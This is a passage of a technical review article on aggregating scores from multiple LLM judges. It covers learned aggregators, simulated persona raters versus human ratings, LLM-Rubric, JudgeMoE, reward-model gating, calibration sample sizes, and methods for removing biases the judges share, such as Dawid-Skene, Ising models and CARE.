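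The measure of importance was 1 minus the p-value of each judge's curve. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong in the data if the judge's score had no effect. It indicates how confident one can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. With 1,600 training answers, a judge that moves the prediction by a fifth of a point might have a p-value of 0.001 and so an importance of 0.999, while a judge that moves it by four points can't score higher than 1. Overlap between judges also distorts the ranking. If the honesty and truthfulness judges usually give similar scores, either one adds little once the other is in the model, so honesty may look unimportant even though the raters care about it. The 20 runs varied the model's settings, so they do not show whether the ranking would hold for other answers or raters.

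The hackathon team used a more informative method, a partial dependence plot. To make one, they set one judge's score to a fixed value for every answer, averaged the model's predictions, and repeated this across the scale. In a GAM, the result is that judge's curve, moved up or down by a constant, so its height shows the size of the effect in rating points. Fernando Avalos, another team member, reports in a section of Faustino's post that the curves for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style rose steadily, while those for harmlessness, privacy and bias were flat or wavy.

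The two methods agree that harmlessness had little influence, which Sprejer and colleagues call concerning for safety-critical uses. In the invented example above, an answer whose harmlessness score falls from 4 to 0 loses only 0.2 points. Fitting to minimize average error can easily produce a curve this flat, because rare mistakes hardly affect the average. If one answer in 200 is dangerous and the aggregator overrates it by 5 points, its squared error of 25 adds only 0.125 to an average squared error of around 3. The choice of raters also matters, since only a few of the 14 descriptions mention safety, ethics or privacy.

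A low weight therefore doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harm, or that a developer can drop the harmlessness judge to save money. Faustino raises the idea of putting a fixed rule on top of the learned function. Such a rule could reject any answer with a harmlessness score below 2, whatever the other judges' scores.

### What the robustness tests measured

Sprejer and colleagues also tested what happens when some of the ratings or judges are bad. They corrupted the ratings by replacing a growing share of the simulated raters with distorted versions. Some rated up to 2 points too high or too low, some added random noise of about 3 points, and some squeezed their scores into the range from 2 to 8.

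Random noise did the least damage, and R² stayed above 0.50 with 30% of the raters affected. This is expected, because errors that average zero make the fitted curves less precise without biasing them. Systematic shifts and squeezed scales did more harm, and R² fell below 0.40 with half of the raters affected.

Squeezing the scales lowers R² by a surprising amount, almost 0.2. Squeezing turns a rating y into 2 + 0.6y. If half of the training ratings change in this way, a prediction p should move to about 1 + 0.8p, which is never more than one point from the original. Judging by the variation in the hackathon's ratings, that should lower R² by only a few hundredths. The researchers don't say whether they also distorted the test ratings, so the cause of the larger drop is unclear.

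Five distortions applied to the judges changed each judge's scores but kept its ranking of the answers. They made the scores too harsh, too generous or too close to the middle of the scale, or shifted them all up or down. The plain mean lost up to 40% of its R², while the GAM, the network and the linear regression stayed fairly stable.

How impressive this stability is depends on whether the researchers refitted the aggregators after distorting the judges. They don't say, but they attribute the stability to the learned models estimating each judge's calibration "during training", which implies that they did. In that case, stability is close to guaranteed. If a judge's scores change but keep their order, each new score still corresponds to one old score, so a flexible enough curve can undo the change. The test then shows that an aggregator can adapt to an oddly calibrated judge when it has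 fresh target scores to learn from.

In practice, a judge is more likely to change after fitting, for example when its developer updates the underlying model. An aggregator with fixed curves may then do worse than the mean. Suppose the truthfulness judge in the earlier example becomes harsher and gives the accurate answer a 2 instead of a 3. The GAM's prediction drops from 7.2 to 5.2, because its truthfulness curve is steep at that point. The rescaled mean drops only from 6.7 to 5.8. Anyone using a learned aggregator would need to recheck it against new target scores whenever a judge changes.

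### A model predicting a model

All these results measure how well some language models predict another's ratings. Sprejer and colleagues concede that this is circular and that they did not check the simulated ratings against human ones. Manifund's *Interpretable multi-LLM judge system for alignment evaluation*, a later travel-grant request by a collaborator, still lists comparison with human ratings as future work.

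Circularity can inflate R². Suppose Llama 3.1 405B overrates confident-sounding answers when it plays a professor or a lawyer, and the judges overrate them too. The judges' scores then help predict the model's mistake, so the aggregator can raise R² by reproducing it. If the target were human ratings, the same mistake would lower R², and the aggregator would learn to give less weight to the judges that make it.

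A high R² on simulated ratings is therefore weak evidence of agreement with people, even if the simulation is good. An R² of 0.578 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 between the predictions and the simulated ratings. If the simulated ratings correlate at 0.8 with human ones, and the aggregator's errors are uncorrelated with the simulation's, the predictions correlate with human ratings at 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. Shared errors could lower that correlation to 0.22, and complementary errors could raise it to almost 1. Measuring the actual correlation requires human ratings.

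The paper defends simulated ratings as a practical substitute for human ones, citing earlier work that used model feedback to replace or supplement human labels in training. For the substitution to work here, the average of the simulated raters must match the average of real people, and the differences between simulated raters must resemble the differences between people. There is better evidence for the first condition than for the second.

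### How well simulated raters match people

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early framework for training language models on simulated feedback, found that its simulated annotators agreed closely with human ones. They also shared some human biases, such as a preference for long answers and lists. These shared biases are useful for predicting preferences, because an aggregator is supposed to reproduce people's biases too. However, the comparison involved only 13 crowdworkers, and the simulated annotators had some biases of their own. The best training settings also differed between simulated and human feedback.

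Simulating a particular kind of person is harder. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) asked models to predict users' preferences from descriptions of them and found low and inconsistent agreement with the users' real choices. The models did better when they could report how certain they were, and in high-certainty cases they predicted a user's choices better than other people did. Sprejer and colleagues kept all their simulated ratings, whatever the model's confidence, and suggest filtering or weighting them as a future improvement.

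*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), the largest recent test, compared simulated groups of raters with real ones. It used 43,402 judgments by 971 people, who rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale. The researchers gave the same texts to 23 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, with and without a description of the rater's gender, age, race or education. They then compared the probability each model assigned to each rating with the share of people in each demographic group who chose it.

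The score is 1 minus the earth mover's distance divided by 4. That distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of levels it moves. In one example, two of four men rated a comment at the second level of offensiveness and the other two at the third. Llama 70B, told to answer as a man, gave the five levels probabilities of 0.12, 0.46, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.01. The distance between this distribution and the men's is 0.35, so the score is 1 − 0.35/4, or about 0.91.

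Adding a description helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models (those given the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), hurt five and made no difference to two. It also had opposite effects on different groups, which the averages don't show. For offensiveness, telling these models to answer as a Black person moved their ratings further from those of real Black raters, lowering the score by 0.074. For Black women, the score fell by 0.087. Scores for White raters and for men rose slightly when the results for all three tasks were pooled.

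The descriptions often pushed ratings toward a stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 1, real women's offensiveness ratings were only 0.003 above the general average, but telling a tuned model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. Asian raters' politeness ratings for emails were 0.027 below average, but the models' ratings moved 0.029 in the opposite direction. Larger models matched people better overall, but adding a description helped them no more than small ones.

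These findings apply only indirectly to the 14 simulated raters. Most of the raters are described by profession instead of race or gender, and they rate answers to questions, not offensive comments. Llama 3.1 405B is also larger than any model in the test, though it comes from the same family as two of them. But the mechanism that Occhipinti and colleagues describe could easily apply here. A model playing a CEO may follow the stereotype that CEOs want short answers, and the aggregator would then learn how much a stereotypical CEO values brevity.

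Even when a model follows a description faithfully, the description leaves out most of what makes people differ. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that, across a range of text-rating tasks, the kinds of characteristics used in these descriptions usually explain less than 10% of the variation in people's ratings. Every run of the simulated lawyer starts from the same sentence, so the runs may not reproduce the disagreements between real lawyers. Simulated groups can also be too similar to each other. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that a model often gave very similar responses for groups whose real responses were very different.

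*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways to write a persona prompt, from "You are a…" to a mock interview, and warns that small changes in wording can alter the results. Sprejer and colleagues used one template throughout. When *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared prompting methods, describing the rater gave the most variable results and was often the worst method.

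*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models that imitated real individuals using detailed personal data. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they imitated, and the data made them only modestly more accurate. The paper also cites a more encouraging study, which built simulations of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. These simulations predicted the people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. However, a two-hour interview provides much more information than a one-sentence description, and answering a survey is a different task from rating a model's output.

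A person's past ratings are a more direct source of information. In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 preference judgments from 32 trained annotators, who chose answer A, answer B or neutral. They then showed models a few of each annotator's earlier choices, in some cases with the annotator's reasons. The best setup improved accuracy by 9.9 percentage points for harmlessness and 5.8 for helpfulness over a model given no examples. Examples from a different annotator helped far less, so the models were using information specific to the annotator. Accuracy was still low, averaging 50.5% for harmlessness and 53.7% for helpfulness when the examples included both choices and reasons. The method did not beat a baseline that always predicts an annotator's most common choice.

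Role-play may also be the wrong way to use what a model has learned about people. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) favors asking a model directly how a group would rate something, and cites earlier findings that models describe the spread of opinions in a group more accurately than they reproduce it by playing its members. When the target is the mean of all raters, a developer could ask the model for the average rating that a varied group of users would give. Sprejer and colleagues did not try this, and the estimate would need the same check against people.

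Imperfect simulated ratings can still be useful alongside human ones. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a developer's human raters don't represent the eventual users. Its method estimates a system's average quality by combining two models. One predicts human ratings with the help of simulated ones, and the other reweights the human sample to resemble the users. The estimate is valid if either model is good enough, so it can still be valid when the simulated raters are poor. Fitting the prediction model requires some human ratings, which the ten-judge study did not have.

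## Learning the combination from ratings by real people

Ratings from real people let an aggregator correct mistakes that a simulation would share with the judges. But real people are harder to predict than a simulation. They use rating scales differently, disagree about what makes an answer good, and each have time to rate only a few dozen answers.

LLM-Rubric learns how each person rates, while JudgeMoE learns how much to rely on each judge for each answer.

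### LLM-Rubric: a prediction for each rater

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, tried to predict how satisfied a particular person would be with a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. The conversations were about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the conversation and answers nine multiple-choice questions, one at a time. Eight cover specific qualities, such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations. The ninth asks for overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4.
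2. For each question, the system records the probability that the model gives to every possible answer. This produces about three dozen numbers per conversation.
3. A small neural network turns those numbers into the probabilities that a particular rater would answer 1, 2, 3 or 4.
4. The predicted rating is the mean of those probabilities. If they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8.

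The personal part is in the third step. The network's first layer computes

z = σ((W + Wᵃ)x),

where x is the list of probabilities with a constant 1 added, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. All raters share the weights W, and Wᵃ is an adjustment for rater a. Suppose the shared weight on a high conciseness score is 1.0. If one rater's adjustment is +0.8 and another's is −0.6, conciseness gets a weight of 1.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. An adjustment to the weight on the constant can raise or lower all of a generous or strict rater's predictions. The later layers have the same structure.

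Hashemi and colleagues first trained the network to predict people's answers to all nine questions, then trained it further on overall satisfaction alone. The training data were 250 conversations in which a model played the user. Three of 24 professional raters assessed each conversation, which gave 741 usable sets of answers, or about 31 per rater. For the main test, 13 of the same raters themselves held 223 conversations with the assistants and rated their own experience.

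The table shows results on those 223 conversations. Typical error is the root-mean-square error in points on the four-point scale.

| Method | Typical error | Correlation with the person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average rating | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's own satisfaction rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same rating, adjusted for each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |
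| LLM-Rubric without the adjustments for each rater | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| LLM-Rubric plus the rater's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.29 | 0.72 |

LLM-Rubric's error is less than half that of the uncalibrated model. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that it accounts for about three quarters of the variation in people's ratings, but their correlations rule this out. A prediction's R² can't exceed the square of its correlation, so with a correlation of 0.35, R² is at most 0.12 and the typical error should be at least about 0.77, not 0.42. Averaging correlations computed separately for each rater might explain some of the gap, but the version with no adjustments for raters has the same problem. The researchers describe the correlations as the more important measure, and these show a real but modest improvement. For comparison, Sprejer and colleagues' predictions had a correlation of about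 0.76 with their simulated ratings, though the task was different and GPT-3.5 is an old model.

Removing the adjustments for each rater hurt the system's performance more than removing either stage of training. Without the first stage, which used people's answers to all nine questions, the correlation fell to 0.23. Most of the rubric questions also helped, except the one about redundancy, which made almost no difference. Removing the question about how many claims had a citation cut the correlation to 0.08, a surprisingly large drop given that three other questions also dealt with sources.

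In the last row of the table, the network also received the person's own answers to the eight specific questions, and the correlation doubled to 0.72. A person's mood at the time probably affects all their answers, so this is an optimistic ceiling. Still, the weakest part of the system seems to be the model's answers to the rubric questions, not the way the network combines them.

Each training conversation had three raters, so Hashemi and colleagues could test how well other people's answers predict a rater's satisfaction. The correlation was 0.36 with the other raters' answers to the eight rubric questions as an extra input and no personal adjustments. Adjusting for how the rater used the scale raised it to 0.48. LLM-Rubric reached 0.40 on the same conversations without human answers to the rubric questions.

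A developer who wants one score per conversation still has to combine the ratings predicted for each rater. Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging over trusted raters, but a different rule may work better for some uses. Lawyers searching for relevant documents, for example, might take the highest prediction, so that they review anything at least one colleague would have flagged. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) still uses the same basic design, leaving the judge unchanged and fitting a function from the judge's rubric scores to human scores.

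### JudgeMoE: weights for each answer

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives several models the same question, whereas LLM-Rubric gives one model several questions. JudgeMoE uses six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The system keeps each judge's probabilities for every score, because different probabilities can produce the same expected score. On a scale from 1 to 3, a judge that gives 1 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each has an expected score of 2, as does a judge that gives 2 a probability of 1.

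A small network called a gate takes each judge's probabilities for an answer, along with summaries such as how spread out they are, and gives the judge a weight for that answer. The weights add up to 1. The gate doesn't receive the answer itself, so the weights depend only on the judges' probabilities. Liu and colleagues trained the gate by comparing the final scores with human ones.

The system then combines the judges with a weighted geometric mean. For each score level k, it multiplies the judges' probabilities together after raising each to the power of that judge's weight:

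q(k) ∝ (p₁(k)^w₁ × p₂(k)^w₂ × …)^(1/T).

The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. T is a setting called the temperature, and values below 1 make the strongest levels stronger. Liu and colleagues used T = 0.7.

In an invented example with two judges and three score levels, the gate gives judge A a weight of 0.8 and judge B a weight of 0.2.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Expected score |
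|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.60 |
| Judge B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.115 | 0.249 | 0.545 | – |
| Raised to the power 1/0.7 | 0.045 | 0.137 | 0.420 | – |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.075 | 0.228 | 0.697 | 2.62 |

For score 3, the geometric mean is 0.70^0.8 × 0.20^0.2 = 0.545. The final score of 2.62 is slightly higher than either judge's score, which is impossible with an ordinary average. It happens here because the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely level.

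Multiplication also lets any judge sharply reduce the combined probability of a rating by giving that rating a probability near zero. Suppose judge B changes its probabilities to 0.2, 0.799 and 0.001. The combined probability of a 3 falls from 70% to 32%, even though judge B has only a fifth of the weight. With a weighted arithmetic mean, it would fall only from 60% to 56%. The geometric mean therefore works well when the judges broadly agree, but badly when one is confidently wrong, unless the gate gives that judge almost no weight.

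Keeping each judge's full probabilities mattered less than the design suggests. With only each judge's top score as input, the average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.263. Adding the expected score raised it to 0.367, and the full system reached 0.383, so someone who can get only the top and expected scores from each judge would lose little.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes another way to choose weights for each answer. It trains a separate model to predict how reliable each judge will be on a given text, keeps the judges predicted to be most reliable, and weights their scores in proportion to their predicted reliability.

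### How JudgeMoE compares with simpler methods

Liu and colleagues tested JudgeMoE on five datasets with human ratings, using two scales for the judges, which gives ten conditions. The datasets cover news summaries (SummEval), chat replies (TopicalChat), explanations of reasoning (ROSCOE), assistant answers (HelpSteer2) and translations (WMT MQM). The "fixed weights" in the table also come from human ratings. They are lower for judges whose errors are large or overlap with those of other judges, but they stay the same for every answer. All figures are Spearman correlations.

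| Dataset and scale | JudgeMoE | Fixed weights | Equal weights | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, 1–5 | 0.513 | 0.431 | 0.442 | 0.469 |
| SummEval, 1–10 | 0.610 | 0.649 | 0.640 | 0.566 |
| TopicalChat, 1–5 | 0.436 | 0.493 | 0.311 | 0.468 |
| TopicalChat, 1–10 | 0.427 | 0.471 | 0.370 | 0.446 |
| ROSCOE, 1–5 | 0.287 | 0.214 | 0.298 | 0.264 |
| ROSCOE, 1–10 | 0.204 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.077 |
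| HelpSteer2, 1–5 | 0.543 | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.409 |
| HelpSteer2, 1–10 | 0.539 | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.385 |
| WMT MQM, 1–5 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.141 |
| WMT MQM, 1–10 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.150 | 0.180 |

JudgeMoE's average was 0.079 higher than that of equal weights, which was a statistically clear gain. Its lead of 0.042 over the best single judge was inconclusive (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.088), as was its similar lead over fixed weights. Liu and colleagues then added six conditions from HelpSteer2's validation data and two other datasets, FLASK and WildBench. Across all 16 conditions, JudgeMoE scored an average of 0.039 higher than the best single judge and beat it in 12. The comparison is demanding because the researchers picked the best judge for each condition after seeing the results.

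Fixed weights are harder to beat. JudgeMoE led them by 0.025 across the sixteen conditions, but the result was again inconclusive. The whole lead came from the original ten conditions, and on the six added ones JudgeMoE was behind by an average of 0.004.

The results on the original ten are probably also too favorable. Liu and colleagues list as many answers for these conditions as the full datasets contain, which suggests that the results include answers used to train the gate. On HelpSteer2's main data, JudgeMoE led fixed weights by 0.114 and 0.094, but on the separate validation data it led by only 0.018 and 0.020. The paper's appendix reports averages for the other four datasets on held-out answers only. JudgeMoE scored 0.298 in one analysis and 0.315 in another, while fixed weights scored 0.337, although JudgeMoE is ahead on the same datasets in the table above. The held-out average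 is noisy, since ROSCOE counts for a quarter of it and has only 151 answers in total, but it is no evidence that choosing weights for each answer works better than fixed weights.

A smaller panel sometimes did better than all six judges. On translations scored from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-7B's scores correlated negatively with human scores. The gate reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average weight to 0.6%, yet JudgeMoE still did far worse than the best single judge. When Liu and colleagues kept only the two judges that did best on validation data and retrained the gate, JudgeMoE's correlation with human scores rose from 0.038 to 0.165.

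Adding a strong judge could also make the combined result worse. COMET, a metric built for translation, reached 0.433 by itself on the 1–10 scale, but adding it to a panel of three language models lowered JudgeMoE's result from 0.247 to 0.162. In some cases, a single larger general model did better than the combination. On four conditions, DeepSeek-V3.2 alone averaged 0.571 and JudgeMoE averaged 0.497, even though running JudgeMoE's six small judges takes an estimated 1.4 times as much computation as running DeepSeek-V3.2.

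No method was best in every condition, so Liu and colleagues also used validation data to choose one for each. The options were a single judge, fixed weights on all six judges or a subset, and JudgeMoE. Choosing this way reached 0.373 on the held-out answers, better than using any one method throughout. Human ratings may therefore be more useful for choosing among simple methods than for training a complicated one.

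### Learned weights inside reward models

Reward models can combine several scores internally. An influential example is ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an answer 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small network called the gate weights them according to the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about explosives than in a request for a poem. The researchers first trained the model to predict ratings of each quality, then froze the scoring part and trained the gate on pairwise preferences. They also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from the other scores, because many of them rose with length. Some of the training ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

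A single model produces all 19 scores at once, so it needs much less computation than a panel, but one misreading of an answer can affect every score. Later in 2024, a variant by Nicolai Dorka predicted a distribution for each quality instead of a single number. Other developers dropped the separate qualities. The Skywork-Reward models, which give a single score and were trained on about 80,000 carefully selected preference pairs, took the lead on RewardBench, then the main benchmark for reward models. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers trained a reward model that writes its own criteria for each prompt before scoring the answers.

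### How many ratings the weights need

In a linear regression, fitting p numbers to n ratings raises the squared error on new answers by a fraction of roughly p/n. Ten weights add about 20% with 50 ratings and 1% with 1,000. Learning the weights is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than this. With simulated raters, treating ten judges separately cut the squared error by about 7% compared with rescaling their mean. If linear weights could achieve that whole reduction, they would start to predict better than the rescaled mean at around 120 ratings.

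Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, tested this tradeoff with seven judges and between 20 and 800 ratings. They compared simple weighting schemes with a lookup table, which stores the average human rating for every combination of verdicts. The table can capture any pattern, such as a judge that is reliable only when another one disagrees with it. But seven judges that each answer A, B or tie have 3⁷ = 2,187 possible combinations, and most never appear among a few hundred ratings. The simple schemes had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and 11 of those 16 differences were statistically clear. The table had a lower error on artificial data in which the right answer depended on six verdicts jointly, but only with hundreds of ratings.

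More ratings improved the simple schemes only slowly. On SummEval, going from 32 to 800 ratings cut the squared error by 15%, from 0.051 to 0.044. On votes from Chatbot Arena, going from 50 to 400 ratings cut it from 0.238 to 0.232. Always predicting a 50% chance for each answer would score 0.25, so even with 400 ratings these judges, most of them small, predicted the votes only slightly better than that.

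These counts include only the ratings used to fit the weights. Zhu and colleagues used separate ratings to order the judges and to choose among the fitted schemes. On SummEval, that took another 384 ratings, so the smallest panel needed 416 in total, not 32. When a moderate number of ratings is available, they suggest using half to fit the weights, a quarter to order the judges, and a quarter to choose among the schemes.

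Other studies also point to somewhere between several dozen and several hundred ratings:

- *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted corrections to judges with 20 to 320 human labels and reports that they consistently beat the raw judgments.
- *AutoMetrics* (2025), a method for generating and combining automatic metrics, needed about 80 human-rated examples for a moderate correlation with people.
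- LLM-Rubric did reasonably well with a fifth of its training data, or about 150 sets of answers, and stopped improving much at around 600.

JudgeMoE can need far more ratings. In a test on HelpSteer2, which has over 100,000 ratings, it needed 70% of the training data to get 90% of the full gain with a reward model added to the panel. On SummEval, with another metric added, 40% of a much smaller training set was enough.

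When there are very few human ratings, the safest way to use them is to correct a judge's scale. Quantile matching, for example, gives the judge's scores the same distribution as the human scores. If 60% of a judge's scores are 4 or lower and 60% of human scores are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 correction methods on four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Fourteen clearly improved on the raw scores, but the median Spearman correlation was 0.494 both before and after correction, so a leaderboard would look the same.

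### New tasks and new judges

LLM-Rubric's correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.40 on conversations with a simulated user to 0.35 on conversations with real users. This was a small change, since the subject was still Azure and the raters came from the same group. Hashemi and colleagues did not test other subjects. LLM-Rubric would also have no personal adjustments for a new rater until that person had rated some conversations.

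JudgeMoE did worse when the task changed more. Liu and colleagues trained a three-judge version on human scores and on preferences from other datasets, then tested it on three sets of human votes, again with two scales. It beat the best single judge in only one of the six tests, by about 0.1 percentage points. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 57%, while random guessing would give 50%. This is partly because the judges were small, and the best of them reached only 58%, but the learned weights did not make up for it. Subasic and colleagues likewise found that a correction's success depended more on the dataset than on anything else they varied, and they fitted each correction separately for each dataset, quality and judge.

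There is less evidence on replacing a judge. Neither Hashemi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report testing the old weights after swapping a model. Even changing a prompt could make the old weights unsuitable. When Zhu and colleagues altered the prompt for four of their judges, about a third of the individual verdicts changed. A scheme that can be refitted with a hundred ratings therefore has a practical advantage over one that needs thousands.

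## The case for removing biases the judges share

Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, and learned weights do little better. If every judge adds a point to any answer longer than 500 words, so does any weighted average whose weights add up to 1. The shared bias also makes the judges agree more often, which makes their scores look more trustworthy.

Some researchers therefore want to model shared biases before combining the scores, using few or no human ratings. A shared bias toward long or neatly formatted answers is hard to distinguish from shared good judgment, because both make the judges' scores rise and fall together.

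### Estimating error rates from votes alone

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for combining raters' judgments without an answer key. It starts by treating the majority vote as correct and uses it to estimate how often each rater is wrong. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. In the simplest version, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), so one who is right 90% of the time counts about 2.6 times as much as one who is right 70% of the time.

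The rates at which judges agree contain information about their accuracy. Suppose half of all answers are good, and three judges make independent errors. Judge A is right 90% of the time, judge B 80% and judge C 70%. A and B then agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The only other accuracies that fit these three agreement rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, which would mean that all three judges are usually wrong.

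The method fails when the judges' errors are not independent. Suppose B and C are two versions of the same model, each right 70% of the time, and they agree with each other on 95% of answers. A is still right 90% of the time and agrees with each of them on 66%. If we wrongly assume independence, the only accuracies that fit these agreement rates are 97% for B and C and 67% for A. The method then follows B and C whenever they agree, so it is right 72% of the time, while A alone is right 90% of the time.

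Results with real models are mixed. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on panels of small language models. On two datasets of preferences between AI answers, the method was right about 55% of the time, compared with 70% for a majority vote. It did slightly worse than the majority vote on a third dataset and better on the other three.

### Modeling which judges vote together

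One remedy is to drop the independence assumption and estimate which judges tend to vote together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model from the physics of magnets. If each judge's vote J is 0 or 1 and the true label is y, the probability of a set of votes is

P(J | y) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

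where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ reflects how readily judge j votes 1, and it depends on the true label. Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together and negative if they tend not to. The method estimates all these numbers from unlabeled votes, with the same kind of repeated updating as Dawid and Skene's.

If W is the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant judges. If W depends on the label, the pattern of agreement among the judges is also evidence about the label. For example, judges might vote almost at random on harmless comments but vote alike on toxic ones.

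Balasubramanian and colleagues show how assuming independence can mislead, using an example with three judges. The first votes no and the other two vote yes. A method that assumes independence gives "yes" a probability of 97%, even when it is given each judge's true error rates. The correct probability is 4%. The example is contrived, though, because two of the three judges are wrong more often than right, and this pattern of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. Across all patterns, assuming independence lowers accuracy from about 86% to 84%.

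The gains were larger on real data. The researchers used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and measured how often the combined verdict was right.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Same W for both labels | Separate W for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
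| Is a summary factually correct? | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

None of these tasks involves predicting which of two answers people prefer. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, an August 2026 article for Amazon, Podkopaev recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This helps when some of the judges are redundant, but less when all of them overrate long answers, because the method still has to infer from their votes which answers are good.

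### CARE: separating quality from other shared influences

In CARE, Zhao and colleagues assume that the judges' scores depend on a hidden quality factor, Q, and on one or more hidden confounders, C, which represent the shared bias. A confounder is anything other than quality that affects several judges' scores, such as length. CARE has one version for numerical scores and another for verdicts and preferences.

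**CARE-SVD** handles numerical scores. It starts from the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of judges' scores vary together, and inverts it to get the precision matrix Θ. If the scores are normally distributed, an entry of Θ is zero when two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known. The model implies that Θ = S − L. S contains direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model, and L contains the links created by the hidden factors. The method then takes three steps:

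1. It finds the S and L that minimize ½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖∗). The first term rewards a close fit. ‖S‖₁ adds up the sizes of the direct links, which pushes most of them to zero, and ‖L‖∗ keeps the number of hidden factors small. The settings γ and τ control how strongly each penalty counts.
2. It splits L into eigenvectors. Each one shows how strongly a hidden factor is tied to each judge.
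3. It treats the strongest factor as quality and uses that factor's eigenvector to weight the judges.

The split assumes that there are few direct links and few hidden factors. The factors must be independent of one another and differ in strength, with quality the strongest. Their effects on the judges must also be orthogonal, meaning that if we multiply any two factors' effects on each judge and add up the products, the total is zero.

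Orthogonality is hard to reconcile with the bias CARE is meant to remove. If every judge gives higher scores to better answers and to longer ones, all the products are positive and can't add up to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that small violations cause only small errors. They also suggest subtracting the confounders' weights from the quality weights. In a simulation, this helped when the factors overlapped and did slight harm when they didn't.

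CARE also assumes that quality is the strongest factor in the judges' scores. If the scores vary more with length than with quality, CARE will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the right factor by using a few human-rated answers, or by picking one that affects all competent judges about equally. The human ratings seem safer, because all the judges might also favor long answers about equally.

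**CARE-Tensor** handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. In the simplest case, Q and C each have two values, so there are four types of answer, for example good and long, good and short, bad and long, and bad and short. The method uses S to divide the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them. For every combination of three judges, one from each group, it multiplies their scores for each answer and averages the products over all the answers. The resulting three-dimensional table T has the form

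T = Σ π × μ₁ ⊗ μ₂ ⊗ μ₃.

The sum runs over the four types of answer. π is the share of answers of that type, μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ are the average scores that the three groups of judges give them, and ⊗ means multiplying every combination of entries. Under fairly general conditions, only one set of shares and averages fits T, whereas many would fit products of just two scores. CARE again relies on the strongest factor in L to decide which two of the four types are good. It then uses each answer's scores to calculate the probability that the answer is good.

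Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets, using panels of 11 to 20 models, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Across those six, its error was about 15% lower than that of the plain average. The paper's headline figure is a 26.8% reduction in error relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback. Relative to the plain average on the same dataset, the reduction was 9%.

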